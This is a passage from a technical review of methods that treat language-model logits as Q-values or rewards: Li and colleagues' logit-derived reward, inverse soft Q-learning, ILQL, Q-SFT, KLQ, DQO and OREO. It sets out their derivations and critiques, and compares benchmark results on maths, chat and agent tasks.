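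Li and colleagues derive this formula and accept that text common in the training data earns a higher reward. However, the formula considerably weakens their claim to have found a hidden reward model. Ranking by likelihood is an old idea with known faults, including a bias towards short answers, because log-probabilities are never positive and an extra token can never raise the total.

The formula also shows what reinforcement learning on this reward would do. If training keeps the full entropy bonus, the base model is already optimal and nothing changes. Without the bonus, the best policy always writes the single most likely response. If training instead uses a KL penalty towards the base model, the solution derived earlier gives

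π\*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + 1/β)

Li and colleagues used a coefficient of β = 0.01, which makes the exponent 101. The optimum is therefore an extremely sharpened version of the base model, although a short training run would stop well before reaching it.

Li and colleagues use their second theorem to argue that such training helps. The base model's shortfall in true reward grows at most with the square of the response length, because one bad token can lead to others, while the trained policy's shortfall grows at most in proportion to the length. The theorem compares worst-case limits, so it doesn't establish that the trained policy is better in any given case, and it relies on the same assumption about human authors. They add that repeating the process would bring no further gain.

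### The benchmark results

Li and colleagues tested the recovered reward on RM-Bench, where a reward model must pick the better of two responses and guessing scores 50%. They recovered the reward from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and compared it with four trained reward models, all from 2024 or earlier, and with three ways of prompting the same Qwen model to act as a judge. The table includes the best trained model and the best judge.

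| Method | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Hard pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward read from logits | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
| Trained reward model (Skywork, 8B) | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Prompted judge | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 57.8 | 64.6 |

(The averages are over three difficulty levels, not over the four subjects.)

Matching a trained reward model without any reward training is notable, but the recovered reward does so on average only because of its chat score. It trails the trained model on the other three subjects, and it is close to guessing on code and on the hard pairs. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is also a poor test of the theory because its developers had already trained it on preference data, so its logits don't come from next-token prediction alone.

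Li and colleagues report in an appendix that they gave later tokens less weight, so the scores are not the plain sums that the theory describes. On RM-Bench, each token had 0.93 times the weight of the one before, until the weight reached its minimum of 0.03 at the 50th token. With unequal weights the V terms no longer cancel, so the score depends partly on the constants that next-token training leaves undetermined. The paper doesn't report scores without this weighting, so we can't tell how well the reward in the theorem would have done.

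The weighting matters even more in the reinforcement learning experiment. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with a reward recovered from the model itself, and its average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. Each token's weight in the reward was 0.95 times the previous token's, with no minimum. In a long solution, the first 20 tokens had 64% of the total weight and the 200th token had a weight of about 0.00004, so the reward could hardly have depended on whether the final answer was right.

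A more likely explanation is that training made the model's solutions more orderly. In the paper's example, the untrained model drifts into Python code and invented program output, while the trained one gives a short, clear solution. Greedy decoding or beam search might bring some of the same benefit without training, but the paper doesn't test them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on its own reward may reinforce its biases and factual errors, and suggest adding occasional feedback from people or rules.

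### Asking the model for a verdict

To use the model as a judge, the developer shows it a question and an answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward. The reward is then the likelihood of "Yes" rather than of the answer, so an answer that the model would rarely write can score well if the model classifies it as correct. In the table above, the judge was worse on average but better on maths and on the hard pairs.

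Li and colleagues present this as a special case of their reward, with "Yes" as a one-token response, but the match isn't exact. The state before "Yes" now contains the answer under review, so its V differs between answers and doesn't cancel. Their formula would give the raw logit of "Yes", whereas judges use the probability, which requires normalising that logit against those of the other tokens.

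An instruction can also change how the logits rank responses, even if it doesn't ask the model to judge them. Li and colleagues put one of four professional roles in the system prompt and scored responses by their likelihood under that prompt. On pairs of academic answers, the preferred answer scored higher 76.9% of the time under the academic prompt and 30.4% of the time under the entertainment prompt. The reward implied by the logits therefore depends on the instruction, which the developer has to choose.

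### Attempts to correct the likelihood reward

To remove the bias towards short answers, *Beyond Imitation* subtracts the log-probability under a checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning:

r(s,a) = log π_final(a|s) − log π_half(a|s)

This reward measures how much the second half of fine-tuning raised the probability of each token, so common text no longer scores well just for being common. In a worked example about overtime pay, changing a multiplier from 1.2 to 2.2 lowers the reward at the wrong digit. Policy-gradient training with this reward improved on the fine-tuned versions of four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The reward still comes only from the demonstrations, so it favours whatever the model was learning from them during the second half of fine-tuning.

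Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LC-ERD*, accept that logits are a latent soft Q-function but object that the recovered reward measures likelihood rather than sound reasoning. For each problem, they sample several solutions from the base model and keep those that pass a check on the final result. They combine these into a consensus distribution over next tokens. Leaving out the discount factor, the new reward is

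r(s,a) = log π_base(a|s) + c[D(s) − D(s′)]

where D is the KL divergence between the current policy and the consensus, and c is a weight. A token earns a bonus if it leads to a state where the two agree more closely. Chen and colleagues report reasoning accuracy 8.5% to 14.2% better than that of standard rewards read from the model itself.

These bonuses also cancel over a whole response, except for the values of D at the two ends, which again leaves mostly the base model's likelihood. The new information about correctness probably enters through another part of the loss, which pulls the model's logits towards those of the verified solutions. So even this follow-up, which starts from the theory, needs a check from outside the logits to tell whether a likely answer is correct.

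### Training the logits as Q-values

Inverse soft Q-learning restores the missing penalty on the reward and continues training with it. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the resulting loss for each token of human text is next-token training plus one term. Without the discount factor, it is

−log π(a|s) + λ[log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′)]²

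The bracket contains the recovered reward, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At λ = 0 the method is ordinary fine-tuning. The penalty links each state to the next, and it would be zero if every state's value equalled the total negative log-probability of the remaining text. It therefore favours some constants over others.

Wulfmeier and colleagues continue training a pretrained model's logits as Q-values. Because the initial state values could be arbitrarily wrong, they considered adding a KL penalty or separate outputs for values and advantages, but needed neither. B-Coder did have to train its value head first, probably because its Q-values had to match fixed test rewards, whereas the likelihood term in Wulfmeier and colleagues' method keeps the token probabilities in place while the state values adjust.

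With T5 and PaLM 2 models, which are now long out of date, the method modestly improved results on summarisation, mathematics and translation, and made outputs more varied. In English-to-German translation, the value of λ that scored best on the development set raised the test score from 32.3 to 34.6 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Updating the smallest T5 model took only slightly longer, 196 milliseconds instead of 189, because the basic version of the method needs no samples from the model.

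A year earlier, *SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) had applied inverse soft Q-learning to language models to stop small errors from compounding. Next-token training only covers prefixes that people wrote, so a model that has made a mistake has little guidance on how to continue. The *SequenceMatch* loss also uses text sampled from the model, and the method adds a backspace action that deletes the last token. Backspace lets the model return to an earlier state, so the one-to-one proof above no longer applies, and *SequenceMatch* relies on a discount factor below one instead.

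Cundy and Ermon handled the transition from logits to Q-values more carefully. They added a small network that outputs an offset to the logits, and began with 1,000 to 10,000 steps of likelihood training. Wulfmeier and colleagues dropped the offset but kept a short period of likelihood training at the start. On Llama-2-7B, *SequenceMatch* raised MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles human text, from 0.85 to 0.91. Adding a backspace action to ordinary training gave 0.84, so the gain did not come from backspace alone. With long texts, each *SequenceMatch* training step took about five times as long as a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

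Wulfmeier and colleagues also tested whether the recovered rewards correlate with quality. For models trained by likelihood alone, the rank correlation between total reward and standard quality measures was between −0.05 and 0.04. When training included the penalty and some of the model's own samples, it was 0.41 to 0.65 for summarisation, 0.43 for translation and 0.17 for mathematics. These results are evidence against reading rewards directly from ordinary logits, but the correlations were computed over whole validation sets, which mixed responses to different prompts. Each total includes V at the prompt, which likelihood training leaves arbitrary and the penalty helps to determine. A fairer test would compare several responses to the same prompt, where this term cancels.

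## Learning Q-values as weighted token probabilities

Implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), which Snell and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds value heads to a language model rather than treating its logits as Q-values. The heads take the model's internal features as input and predict Q(s,a) for every token and V(s) for the state. They learn from a fixed set of recorded texts with known rewards, such as logged conversations.

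ILQL trains its Q head with squared error against the target r(s,a) + V(s′). It trains its V head only on the Q-values of recorded tokens, using a squared error that penalises underestimates more than overestimates. Suppose half the records at some state continue with a token worth 1 and half with a token worth 0. Ordinary squared error would put V at 0.5, but weighting underestimates by 0.9 and overestimates by 0.1 puts it at 0.9. V therefore approaches the value of the best recorded token, and ILQL never has to take a maximum over thousands of untested ones. If only one record in ten contains the good token, though, the same weights give a V of 0.5.

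To generate text, ILQL multiplies a supervised model's token probabilities by exp(β(Q(s,a) − V(s))) and rescales them. The sampling weight β corresponds to one divided by the KL coefficient, so a larger β moves the policy further from the supervised model.

### The case against new heads

In *Q-SFT*, Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024) object that a value head starts from random weights. It can use the features the model learned in pretraining, but it discards the probabilities the model learned to give each token. They also argue that squared-error regression is unstable in large networks because the Bellman targets change with the estimates. These two problems could explain why Q-learning methods often did worse than plain supervised fine-tuning in earlier evaluations on language tasks.

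The objection applies only to how ILQL learns its values, because ILQL still uses a supervised model's probabilities when it generates text. Those probabilities could also help with learning, since the Q head has to estimate a value for each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, and almost none of them follow a given text in the data.

B-Coder reuses the logits as advantages but still needs a value head. Q-SFT (Q-learning via supervised fine-tuning) uses the token probabilities as estimates of Q and adds no new outputs.

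### A cross-entropy loss with Bellman weights

Q-SFT starts with two copies of the same pretrained model. The first, π_φ, learns through ordinary next-token training on the recorded texts to approximate π_data, the probability that each token comes next in the dataset.

The second copy, p_θ, learns the values. For each recorded token, Q-SFT computes a Bellman target (shown here without the discount factor, which was between 0.9 and 0.99 in the experiments):

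w(s,a) = r(s,a) + max_b [ p_θ(b|s′) / π_φ(b|s′) ]

The p_θ in the target is a slow-moving average of the model in training. The target then becomes a weight in a cross-entropy loss:

−w log p_θ(a|s) − [(1 − w)/(|A| − 1)] Σ_{b≠a} log p_θ(b|s)

where |A| is the vocabulary size. With a weight of 1, this is ordinary next-token training. With a weight of 0.3, the recorded token gets 30% of the credit and the loss spreads the other 70% evenly over the rest of the vocabulary.

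The target divides by the data probability because, at the minimum of this loss, p_θ is approximately the data probability times the weight. If a token is chosen half the time in the data and its weight is 0.8, p_θ assigns it a probability of about 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Dividing by 0.5 recovers the value of 0.8.

Pretrained probabilities are a better starting point when more of the recorded conversations succeed, because p_θ then has to change less beyond ordinary fine-tuning. If every conversation earned the full reward of 1 and there were no discounting, every weight in the loss would be 1 and p_θ would learn the same distribution as π_φ.

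At generation time, Q-SFT combines the two copies:

π(a|s) ∝ π_φ(a|s) exp(β p_θ(a|s))

This needs no further training, but every token requires a pass through two full-size models.

| | ILQL | Q-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Source of Q-values | New value heads | The model's token probabilities |
| Q-values before training | Random | Pretrained probabilities |
| Loss for Q | Squared error | Weighted cross-entropy |
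| Value of the next state | V head, fitted to recorded tokens | Highest p_θ/π_φ over all tokens |
| Constraint on Q-values | None | Between 0 and 1, summing to 1 |

Hong and colleagues argue that learning values makes better use of mixed-quality data than imitating only the best conversations. In principle, value learning can combine a good opening from one conversation with a good ending from another. For text, this depends entirely on generalisation, because two conversations that have diverged never reach the same state again.

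### What the theorem allows

Hong and colleagues state that the learned probabilities are cautious estimates of Q\*, the Q-function of the best possible policy without a KL penalty:

Q\*(s,a) ≥ p_θ(a|s) ≥ Q\*(s,a) π_data(a|s)

The theorem assumes that no policy can earn a total reward above 1. Rewards in several experiments were negative, with totals as low as −20, so they would have to be rescaled to fit the theorem's assumptions. Hong and colleagues note that rescaling is possible but don't give a formula.

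The theorem also covers only tokens whose Q\* is at least 1/(|A| − 1), or about 0.00002 for GPT-2. Spreading the leftover weight gives even a token with a true value of zero a small positive probability.

The two bounds are far apart for a rare token. A perfect token with a data probability of 0.001 could have a learned value anywhere from 0.001 to 1. The exact solution for p_θ, given in the proof, lies close to the lower bound. If the targets stay between 0 and 1, p_θ exceeds π_data × w by at most 1/(|A| − 1).

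The table shows the effect for three possible last tokens of an answer, for which the Bellman target is the reward. It uses GPT-2's vocabulary and β = 1.

| Token | π_data | Q\* | Learned p_θ | Q-SFT policy | Policy using exact Q\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0.2 | 0.180 | 0.911 | 0.869 |
| B | 0.099 | 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.088 | 0.129 |
| C | 0.001 | 1.0 | 0.001 | 0.0008 | 0.0021 |

Token C is the best choice, but its learned value is only 0.001. Q-SFT makes C slightly less likely than it was in the data and makes A, the worst of the three, more likely. Raising β would favour A even more.

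This happens because the sampling rule counts the data probability twice. The learned p_θ is already roughly the prior times the value, π_data × Q\*, but the rule puts it into the exponent as if it were Q\* alone. The rule then multiplies by π_φ, which brings in the data probability a second time. If we instead normalized p_θ over these three tokens and sampled from it, the probability of B would rise to 0.21 and that of C to 0.004.

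Q-SFT therefore ranks a better token above a more common one only if the better token's value is high enough to make up for its rarity. When good and bad tokens are about equally common in the data, Q-SFT ranks them correctly.

### Dividing by a tiny probability

We could fix the double counting by dividing p_θ by π_φ in the sampling rule, as the Bellman target already does. But this division causes trouble when π_φ is tiny.

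In the example above, the leftover weight gives every other token in the vocabulary a probability of about 0.000015. If π_φ gives one of these tokens a probability of one in a million, the ratio is about 15, even though no state can have a value above 1. The target uses the highest ratio over the whole vocabulary, so it will usually come from a token like this, and the overestimation problem of ordinary Q-learning returns.

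The problem can arise as early as the first update, when π_φ has been fine-tuned but p_θ has not. A token that is common in general text but absent from the dataset can therefore have a very large ratio.

It also leaves a gap in the proof of the upper bound. Hong and colleagues show that p_θ is no higher than its target and conclude that p_θ is no higher than Q\*. But the other half of their proof implies that the target is at least Q\*, and the target may be much higher. So the argument establishes the upper bound only at the last token, where there is no next state. A target above 1 also makes the leftover weight negative. The loss then has no minimum, because it keeps falling as the other tokens' probabilities approach zero.

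Capping the target at 1 would prevent the worst of this, as would taking the maximum only over tokens that are reasonably likely under π_φ. The paper describes neither fix. Since the reported runs did learn something useful, the code may limit the ratio in a way the paper doesn't mention.

### Results on small models

*Q-SFT* appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, but its experiments used old models. For Twenty Questions and WebShop, Hong and colleagues trained GPT-2 medium, a 345-million-parameter model from 2019.

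In Twenty Questions, the model must identify one of 158 objects and loses a point for each question that isn't a correct guess, down to −20. The dataset contained 100,000 games that GPT-3.5 played against itself, with an average score of −17.3. In WebShop, the model searches a simulated online shop for a product that matches a description, and scores between 0 and 1. For ALFWorld, a set of household tasks with text and images, the team trained LLaVA-1.6, a vision-language model.

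| Method | Twenty Questions | WebShop | ALFWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −17.3 | 0.55 | 13.7 |
| ILQL | −14.2 | not tested | 9.5 |
| Offline ArCHer | not tested | 0.57 | not tested |
| Q-SFT | −13.1 | 0.63 | 22.0 |
| Prompting a larger model | −13.2 | 0.60 | 20.7 |

(ArCHer is an actor-critic method for multi-turn tasks. The ALFWorld figures are unweighted averages of the success rates on six types of task.)

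On Twenty Questions, supervised fine-tuning exactly matched the average score in its training data, as expected of imitation. Q-SFT needed about four fewer questions per game than supervised fine-tuning and about one fewer than ILQL. Each score comes from 100 games and the paper reports no error bars, so the lead over ILQL could be partly due to chance.

The ALFWorld results best support the objection to new heads. ILQL did worse than supervised fine-tuning on four of the six task types, while Q-SFT did better than both on all six. But the agent that produced the training data succeeded 34% of the time overall, so it isn't clear that Q-SFT improved on the behaviour it learned from.

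These comparisons also can't show that reusing the probabilities caused the improvement, because Q-SFT differs from ILQL in its loss and its Bellman target as well as in its outputs. Hong and colleagues cite work from 2024 that replaced regression with cross-entropy to make value learning more stable, and that work used a new head. Training a new head with Q-SFT's loss would have separated the effect of the loss from the effect of reusing the probabilities, but the paper reports no such test.

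Another possible explanation is sharpening. Even if every token had the same value, exp(β p_θ) would give extra weight to tokens that were already common, much as a lower sampling temperature does. A fairer baseline would be the supervised model sampled at several temperatures.

Hong and colleagues ran one experiment to test the effect of the prior. They trained on only 10% of the Twenty Questions data, so that knowledge from pretraining would matter more, and compared GPT-2 medium with versions about two and five times as large. Q-SFT clearly outperformed ILQL with the larger models. We would expect this if Q-SFT preserves more of the model's pretrained knowledge, but larger networks may also make regression less stable, which would hurt ILQL regardless of how well it preserved the prior.

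In the remaining tests, on chess, Wordle and robotic manipulation, the models started from random weights, so the results don't measure the effect of the prior. But they suggest that a model can learn useful values with this loss. Q-SFT scored −2.11 on Wordle against −2.08 for ILQL, and picked up an object in 94% of attempts against 92% for Q-transformer, a method designed for robot control.

### Work since 2024

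There appears to be no published replication of Q-SFT on a larger language model, and many later systems still add separate value outputs. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes ILQL as one of two popular ways to learn from recorded multi-turn data. The other trains a Q head directly on the total reward that followed each action, without Bellman targets. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) adds separate Q and V heads and trains the V head with the same asymmetric loss as ILQL. Each head needs only one output because it scores a whole utterance instead of each token.

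Other work separates the language output from the value estimates. *VLM Q-Learning* (2025) trains a critic on Bellman targets while the language head learns from filtered examples. *QLASS* (2025) starts its Q-network from a language model already trained on the task and uses supervised learning to avoid the instability of direct Q-learning.

In *Planning without Search* (2025), Hong, Dragan and Levine, who also wrote Q-SFT, moved away from giving each token a single number. They trained a small network to predict how likely a plan was to lead to various outcomes, and gave those predictions to GPT-4 in words. The system scored 78.2 out of 100 on WebShop, against 57.3 for offline ArCHer, although the ArCHer agent was a fine-tuned GPT-2. When GPT-4 received a single predicted chance of success instead, the score was 55.4, practically the same as with prompting alone.

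*Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the numerical value with a written critique, which the policy uses to revise its action. With models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, this beat PPO on Twenty Questions and customer-service tasks. But a conventional numerical critic predicted outcomes better, explaining 41% of their variation on retail customer service, compared with 33% for the written critic. The critiques therefore seem to help because the policy can act on them, not because they give more accurate values.

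*Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) presents the closest successor to Q-SFT, tested on mathematics problems with Qwen3-1.7B. Like Q-SFT, the method adds no new head and learns by cross-entropy. It reuses a few of the model's existing output logits to predict whether a partly written solution will be correct. This prediction is V(s), and the difference V(s′) − V(s) is the advantage of the token that leads from s to s′. The method never uses a token's own probability as its value, so it avoids Q-SFT's double counting. Like nearly all current methods, according to Yang and colleagues, it trains on final results instead of Bellman targets.

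The main change is to the value model's input, which includes the partial solution and other sampled solutions to the same problem, each marked right or wrong. This cut the squared error in the middle third of a solution from 0.29 to 0.12. Manvi and colleagues then trained a policy on 1,024 samples, using only the differences in value as the signal. Its accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition problems was 29.3%, compared with 9.5% before training and 19.0% for policy-gradient training that scores sampled answers against one another.

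The same procedure reached just 11.5% with an ordinary value function, which saw only the partial solution. Most of the gain in this experiment therefore came from the extra solutions, and avoiding a new head was not enough to make the values useful. Manvi and colleagues trained the value function once and kept it fixed, so they have not shown that it stays accurate as the policy changes.

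## Training a policy and a value function jointly against a reference model

B-Coder and Q-SFT start with Q-values that reflect how common a token is rather than how much reward it leads to. Three methods from 2024 and 2025, KLQ, DQO and OREO, avoid this by measuring only how far the trained model has moved from the base model. They rely on the result, derived earlier, that the optimal policy's log-ratio multiplied by β is the advantage.

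### The log-ratio parametrisation

All three methods build the Q-function from a policy and a value function:

Q(s,a) = β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) + V(s)

Here π is the language model in training and V is a learned number for each state. DQO defines Q to include the reference policy, but its losses are the same. Before training, π equals π_ref, the base model, so the log-ratio is zero and every token in a state has the same Q-value, V(s). Only V starts untrained; in KLQ, for example, it comes from a value head with random weights.

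This definition keeps the policy and the Q-function consistent throughout training. Putting it into the earlier formula for the soft value gives

β log Σₐ π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β) = β log Σₐ π(a|s) exp(V(s)/β) = V(s)

because the probabilities sum to one. So for any π and any V, π is already the optimal policy for the current Q-function, and any change to Q's ranking of tokens changes the policy at the same moment. The definition doesn't restrict Q either, since every Q-function corresponds to exactly one pair of π and V.

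It also removes B-Coder's scale mismatch, since every token starts with an advantage of zero, however unlikely it is under the base model. Training then only has to fit differences in reward. Dividing a token's advantage by β gives the log-ratio of its probability to that under the base model. At β = 0.05, an advantage of 0.1 gives a log-ratio of 2, which makes the token about 7.4 times as likely as under the base model.

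### How KLQ learns from its own samples

KL-regularised Q-learning (KLQ), introduced by Brown and colleagues in 2025, alternates between two phases. First, the current policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, and a reward model scores each finished response. Then the algorithm computes a target Q-value for every token and moves the Q-function towards these targets.

The target depends on how badly each token violates the Bellman equation. The value of the next state is the average Q-value there under the current policy, minus the KL penalty:

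Σ_b π(b|s′) Q(s′,b) − β KL(π(·|s′) ‖ π_ref(·|s′))

This looks expensive, because the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. But the average of β log(π/π_ref) under π is β times the KL divergence, so the two terms cancel and only V(s′) remains. The error for a token is then

δ = r(s,a) + V(s′) − Q(s,a)

A one-step target would simply add δ to the current Q-value. As explained earlier, that carries a final reward back only one position per round of updates. KLQ uses λ-returns, which also add the errors at later tokens, with weights that shrink by a factor λ at each position:

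G_t = Q(s_t,a_t) + δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …

At λ = 0, this is the one-step target. At λ = 1, the intermediate values of V cancel, and the target is the final reward minus the KL penalties at later tokens. Suppose a three-token response earns a reward of 1, V is 0.5 in every state, and the policy still equals the reference.

| Token | Current Q | Target at λ = 0 | Target at λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
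| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

With λ = 0.95, the default in KLQ, the reward reaches all three tokens in one update. Its weight shrinks with distance, falling to 0.08 fifty tokens before the end, where the target depends mostly on V.

KLQ then minimises the average of (Q(s,a) − G)², making four passes over each batch of 192 responses before collecting new ones. The log-ratio is part of Q, so fitting Q trains the language model without a separate policy loss.

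### The equivalence with PPO

The gradient of this loss already looks familiar. Leaving out a factor of two, it is

(Q − G) [β ∇log π(a|s) + ∇V(s)]

The ∇V part is ordinary regression of the value function on its target. The ∇log π part makes a token more likely in proportion to G − Q, which equals

(G − V(s)) − β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s))

That is an estimate of the advantage minus the KL penalty for the token, so the update is a policy-gradient step on the KL-regularised objective. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel showed this in 2017 for training that draws new samples after every gradient step.

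The gradient also explains why KLQ can start with a random value head, whereas B-Coder had to train its value head first. An error in V(s) adds the same amount to the push on every token in that state. If the tokens come from the current policy, these equal additions cancel on average because the probabilities sum to one, so the error adds noise but no bias. B-Coder drew half of each batch from human programs, and for those tokens the additions don't cancel. Errors in V(s′) don't cancel even in KLQ, because each token leads to a different next state. These errors cause the bias discussed below.

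KLQ takes several steps on each batch, so the 2017 result doesn't cover it. Brown and colleagues prove an equivalence for whole rounds of updates instead. They let the Q-function move only a fraction α of the way to its target. If each round then reaches the exact minimum of the loss, the new policy is the one that maximises

E[(π/π_old) Â] − β((1 − α)/α) KL(π ‖ π_old) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_old is the previous policy and Â is the estimated advantage. This is almost the objective of a known PPO variant that penalises distance from the previous policy instead of clipping the update. The main difference is the direction of the KL divergence between the new and previous policies, which is reversed. At α = 0.5 the penalty for leaving the previous policy has the same strength as the penalty for leaving the reference, and at α = 0.1 it is nine times as strong. Caution in updating values is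 therefore the same thing as taking small steps in policy.

The theorem describes an algorithm closely related to the one that Brown and colleagues tested. Their experiments used α = 1, which removes the penalty for moving away from the previous policy, so only the limited number of gradient steps kept each new policy near the old one. They compared their algorithm with a version of PPO that used clipping.

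Even so, the result shows that learning values and adjusting probabilities are nearly the same procedure when the Q-function has this form and the data comes from the current policy. A minor remaining difference is that β fixes the size of the policy update relative to the value update in KLQ, whereas PPO has a separate setting for it. The more important difference is in how the two families can use old data. The optimal π and V satisfy the soft Bellman equation on text from any source, while a policy gradient is correct only for samples from the current policy unless one reweights them. KLQ does not use this advantage because it trains only on fresh samples, and Brown and colleagues leave off-policy training to future work.

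### KLQ's results

Brown and colleagues compared KLQ with PPO on two standard tasks, using Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter model from 2023. In TL;DR, the model summarises Reddit posts, and in Anthropic-HH, it writes the assistant's final reply in a conversation. Each run covered 75,000 responses and took about five hours on four A100 GPUs. The two algorithms' training times differed by at most two minutes.

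KLQ and PPO reached similar rewards, though KLQ was at times slightly behind on Anthropic-HH. Their trade-offs between reward and KL divergence were also much the same as β varied. KLQ used settings that other developers had tuned for PPO, so it may have room to improve.

GPT-4o mini, acting as a judge, preferred KLQ's responses to PPO's more often than not at every β on both tasks. This is weak evidence because each setting used only 32 prompts. The judge compared each pair of responses in both orders, but the resulting 64 verdicts come from only 32 independent cases. If the two models were equally good, a win rate from 32 cases would typically fall within nine points of 50%. Every setting also used the same prompts, so agreement across settings is weaker evidence than it seems. Brown and colleagues suggest that KLQ produced better responses because it treats the KL penalty in a more principled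 way. They ran no test that would distinguish this explanation from chance, and they describe the experiments as preliminary.

### DQO and OREO: learning from scored responses

Two methods from late 2024, DQO and OREO, train on a fixed set of previously collected responses and keep V in a separate network. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced DQO. Two months later, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2024) introduced OREO (offline reasoning optimisation).

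Combining the log-ratio form of Q with the Bellman equation gives

V(s) = r(s,a) − β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) + V(s′)

Wang and colleagues prove that if a policy and a value function satisfy this for every state and token, they are the optimal ones. Applying the equation repeatedly until the end of the text gives

V(s_t) = R − β Σ_{i≥t} log(π(a_i|s_i)/π_ref(a_i|s_i))

where R is the final reward. OREO enforces this second equation at every position in a response. It minimises the squared difference between the two sides twice, once adjusting V with the policy fixed, and once adjusting the probability of token t with V and the later tokens fixed. (DPO uses the equation only at the prompt.)

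DQO starts from the one-step equation and uses λ-returns, but Ji and colleagues got their best results at λ = 1, where DQO's policy loss matches OREO's term for term. The only remaining differences are that OREO adds a small KL penalty to stabilize training, and DQO multiplies each response's loss by an importance weight. This weight is the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the base model, capped at about 2.7, so responses that the current policy has become less likely to write count for less.

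Each training example for DQO and OREO consists of a prompt, a response and a score. DPO needs two responses to the same prompt, one better than the other, so that the value of the prompt cancels and the method doesn't have to estimate it. DQO and OREO estimate that value, so they can learn from each response separately.

DQO suits mathematics, where a program can mark each answer right or wrong. Ji and colleagues sampled 20 solutions per training problem. On the MATH benchmark of competition problems, only 28,295 of the 150,000 solutions from Gemma, one of their base models, were correct. DQO can train on a problem even when all 20 solutions fail, whereas DPO needs a correct solution to pair with a wrong one. The benefit to the policy is small, however, because once V has learned that the model always fails on a problem, another failure changes almost nothing. In tasks where people can only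 compare responses, a developer would also have to train a reward model before using either method.

### Results on mathematics and household tasks

Wang and colleagues tested OREO on GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MATH, and the household tasks in ALFWorld. The baselines include rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the model on its own correct solutions, and KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from individual responses marked good or bad. All figures are percentages of problems or tasks solved.

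| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B: GSM8K | MATH | DeepSeekMath-7B: GSM8K | MATH | MiniCPM-2B: ALFWorld, new rooms | ALFWorld, familiar rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 73.5 | 47.5 | 82.9 | 46.8 | 67.2 | 62.9 |
| Rejection sampling | 74.9 | 50.3 | 83.6 | 47.2 | 68.7 | 79.3 |
| DPO | 74.4 | 49.2 | 82.4 | 47.2 | 69.4 | 64.3 |
| KTO | 73.4 | 48.3 | 82.5 | 46.9 | not tested | not tested |
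| OREO | 77.3 | 52.5 | 85.9 | 49.2 | 79.1 | 80.7 |

OREO did best in every comparison. In mathematics, it beat the best alternative by about two or three points. The largest gain was in unfamiliar rooms, where it completed 13 more of the 134 tasks than DPO did. In familiar rooms, it completed two more of the 140 tasks than rejection sampling did. Over three rounds of sampling and retraining, OREO kept improving while rejection sampling levelled off, perhaps because OREO also learns from the failures in each new batch.

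Ji and colleagues used three base models, each with seven billion parameters. One of them, Qwen2.5-QwQ, is a mathematics model they had fine-tuned to write long solutions. DRO, one of their baselines, is the special case of DQO that treats a whole response as a single action, so it learns one value per prompt. The scores below are for greedy decoding.

| Method | Qwen2.5-QwQ: GSM8K | MATH | Gemma-1.1: GSM8K | MATH | Qwen2: GSM8K | MATH |
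|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.6 | 58.6 | 39.7 | 17.0 | 76.2 | 53.7 |
| Rejection sampling | 82.0 | 71.4 | 53.6 | 21.7 | 84.2 | 57.5 |
| DPO | 82.0 | 68.2 | 63.5 | 23.2 | 85.4 | 58.7 |
| KTO | 78.6 | 61.3 | 50.5 | 18.6 | 86.4 | 58.8 |
| DRO | 79.9 | 66.9 | 62.9 | 24.6 | 86.7 | 58.5 |
| DQO | 83.0 | 74.2 | 64.5 | 24.9 | 88.0 | 59.1 |

DQO had the highest score in every column, though often by a small margin. A one-point lead on GSM8K is a difference of 13 problems, which could be due to chance. On the harder AIME 2024 competition, Qwen2.5-QwQ scored 25.3% after DQO, 23.1% after rejection sampling and 17.4% after DPO.

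The comparison with DRO is the most informative about the benefit of working token by token. On MATH, DQO led DRO by 7.3 points with Qwen2.5-QwQ, whose solutions are much longer, and by less than one point with the other two models. This is consistent with values within a response mattering more as responses get longer. But token-level values were not enough on their own to beat the simpler methods. Without importance weights in the policy loss, DQO's score with Gemma on GSM8K fell from 64.5% to 58.7% or lower, below both DRO and DPO.

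Wang and colleagues provide a partial outside check on DQO. Its code was not public, so they wrote their own version and used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The model scored 75.1% on GSM8K and 49.4% on MATH, barely ahead of DPO and two to three points behind OREO. As a rival team, they may not have found the best settings for DQO. Still, DQO and OREO are almost the same algorithm at λ = 1, so a gap of that size suggests that implementation details matter about as much as the choice between these methods and DPO.

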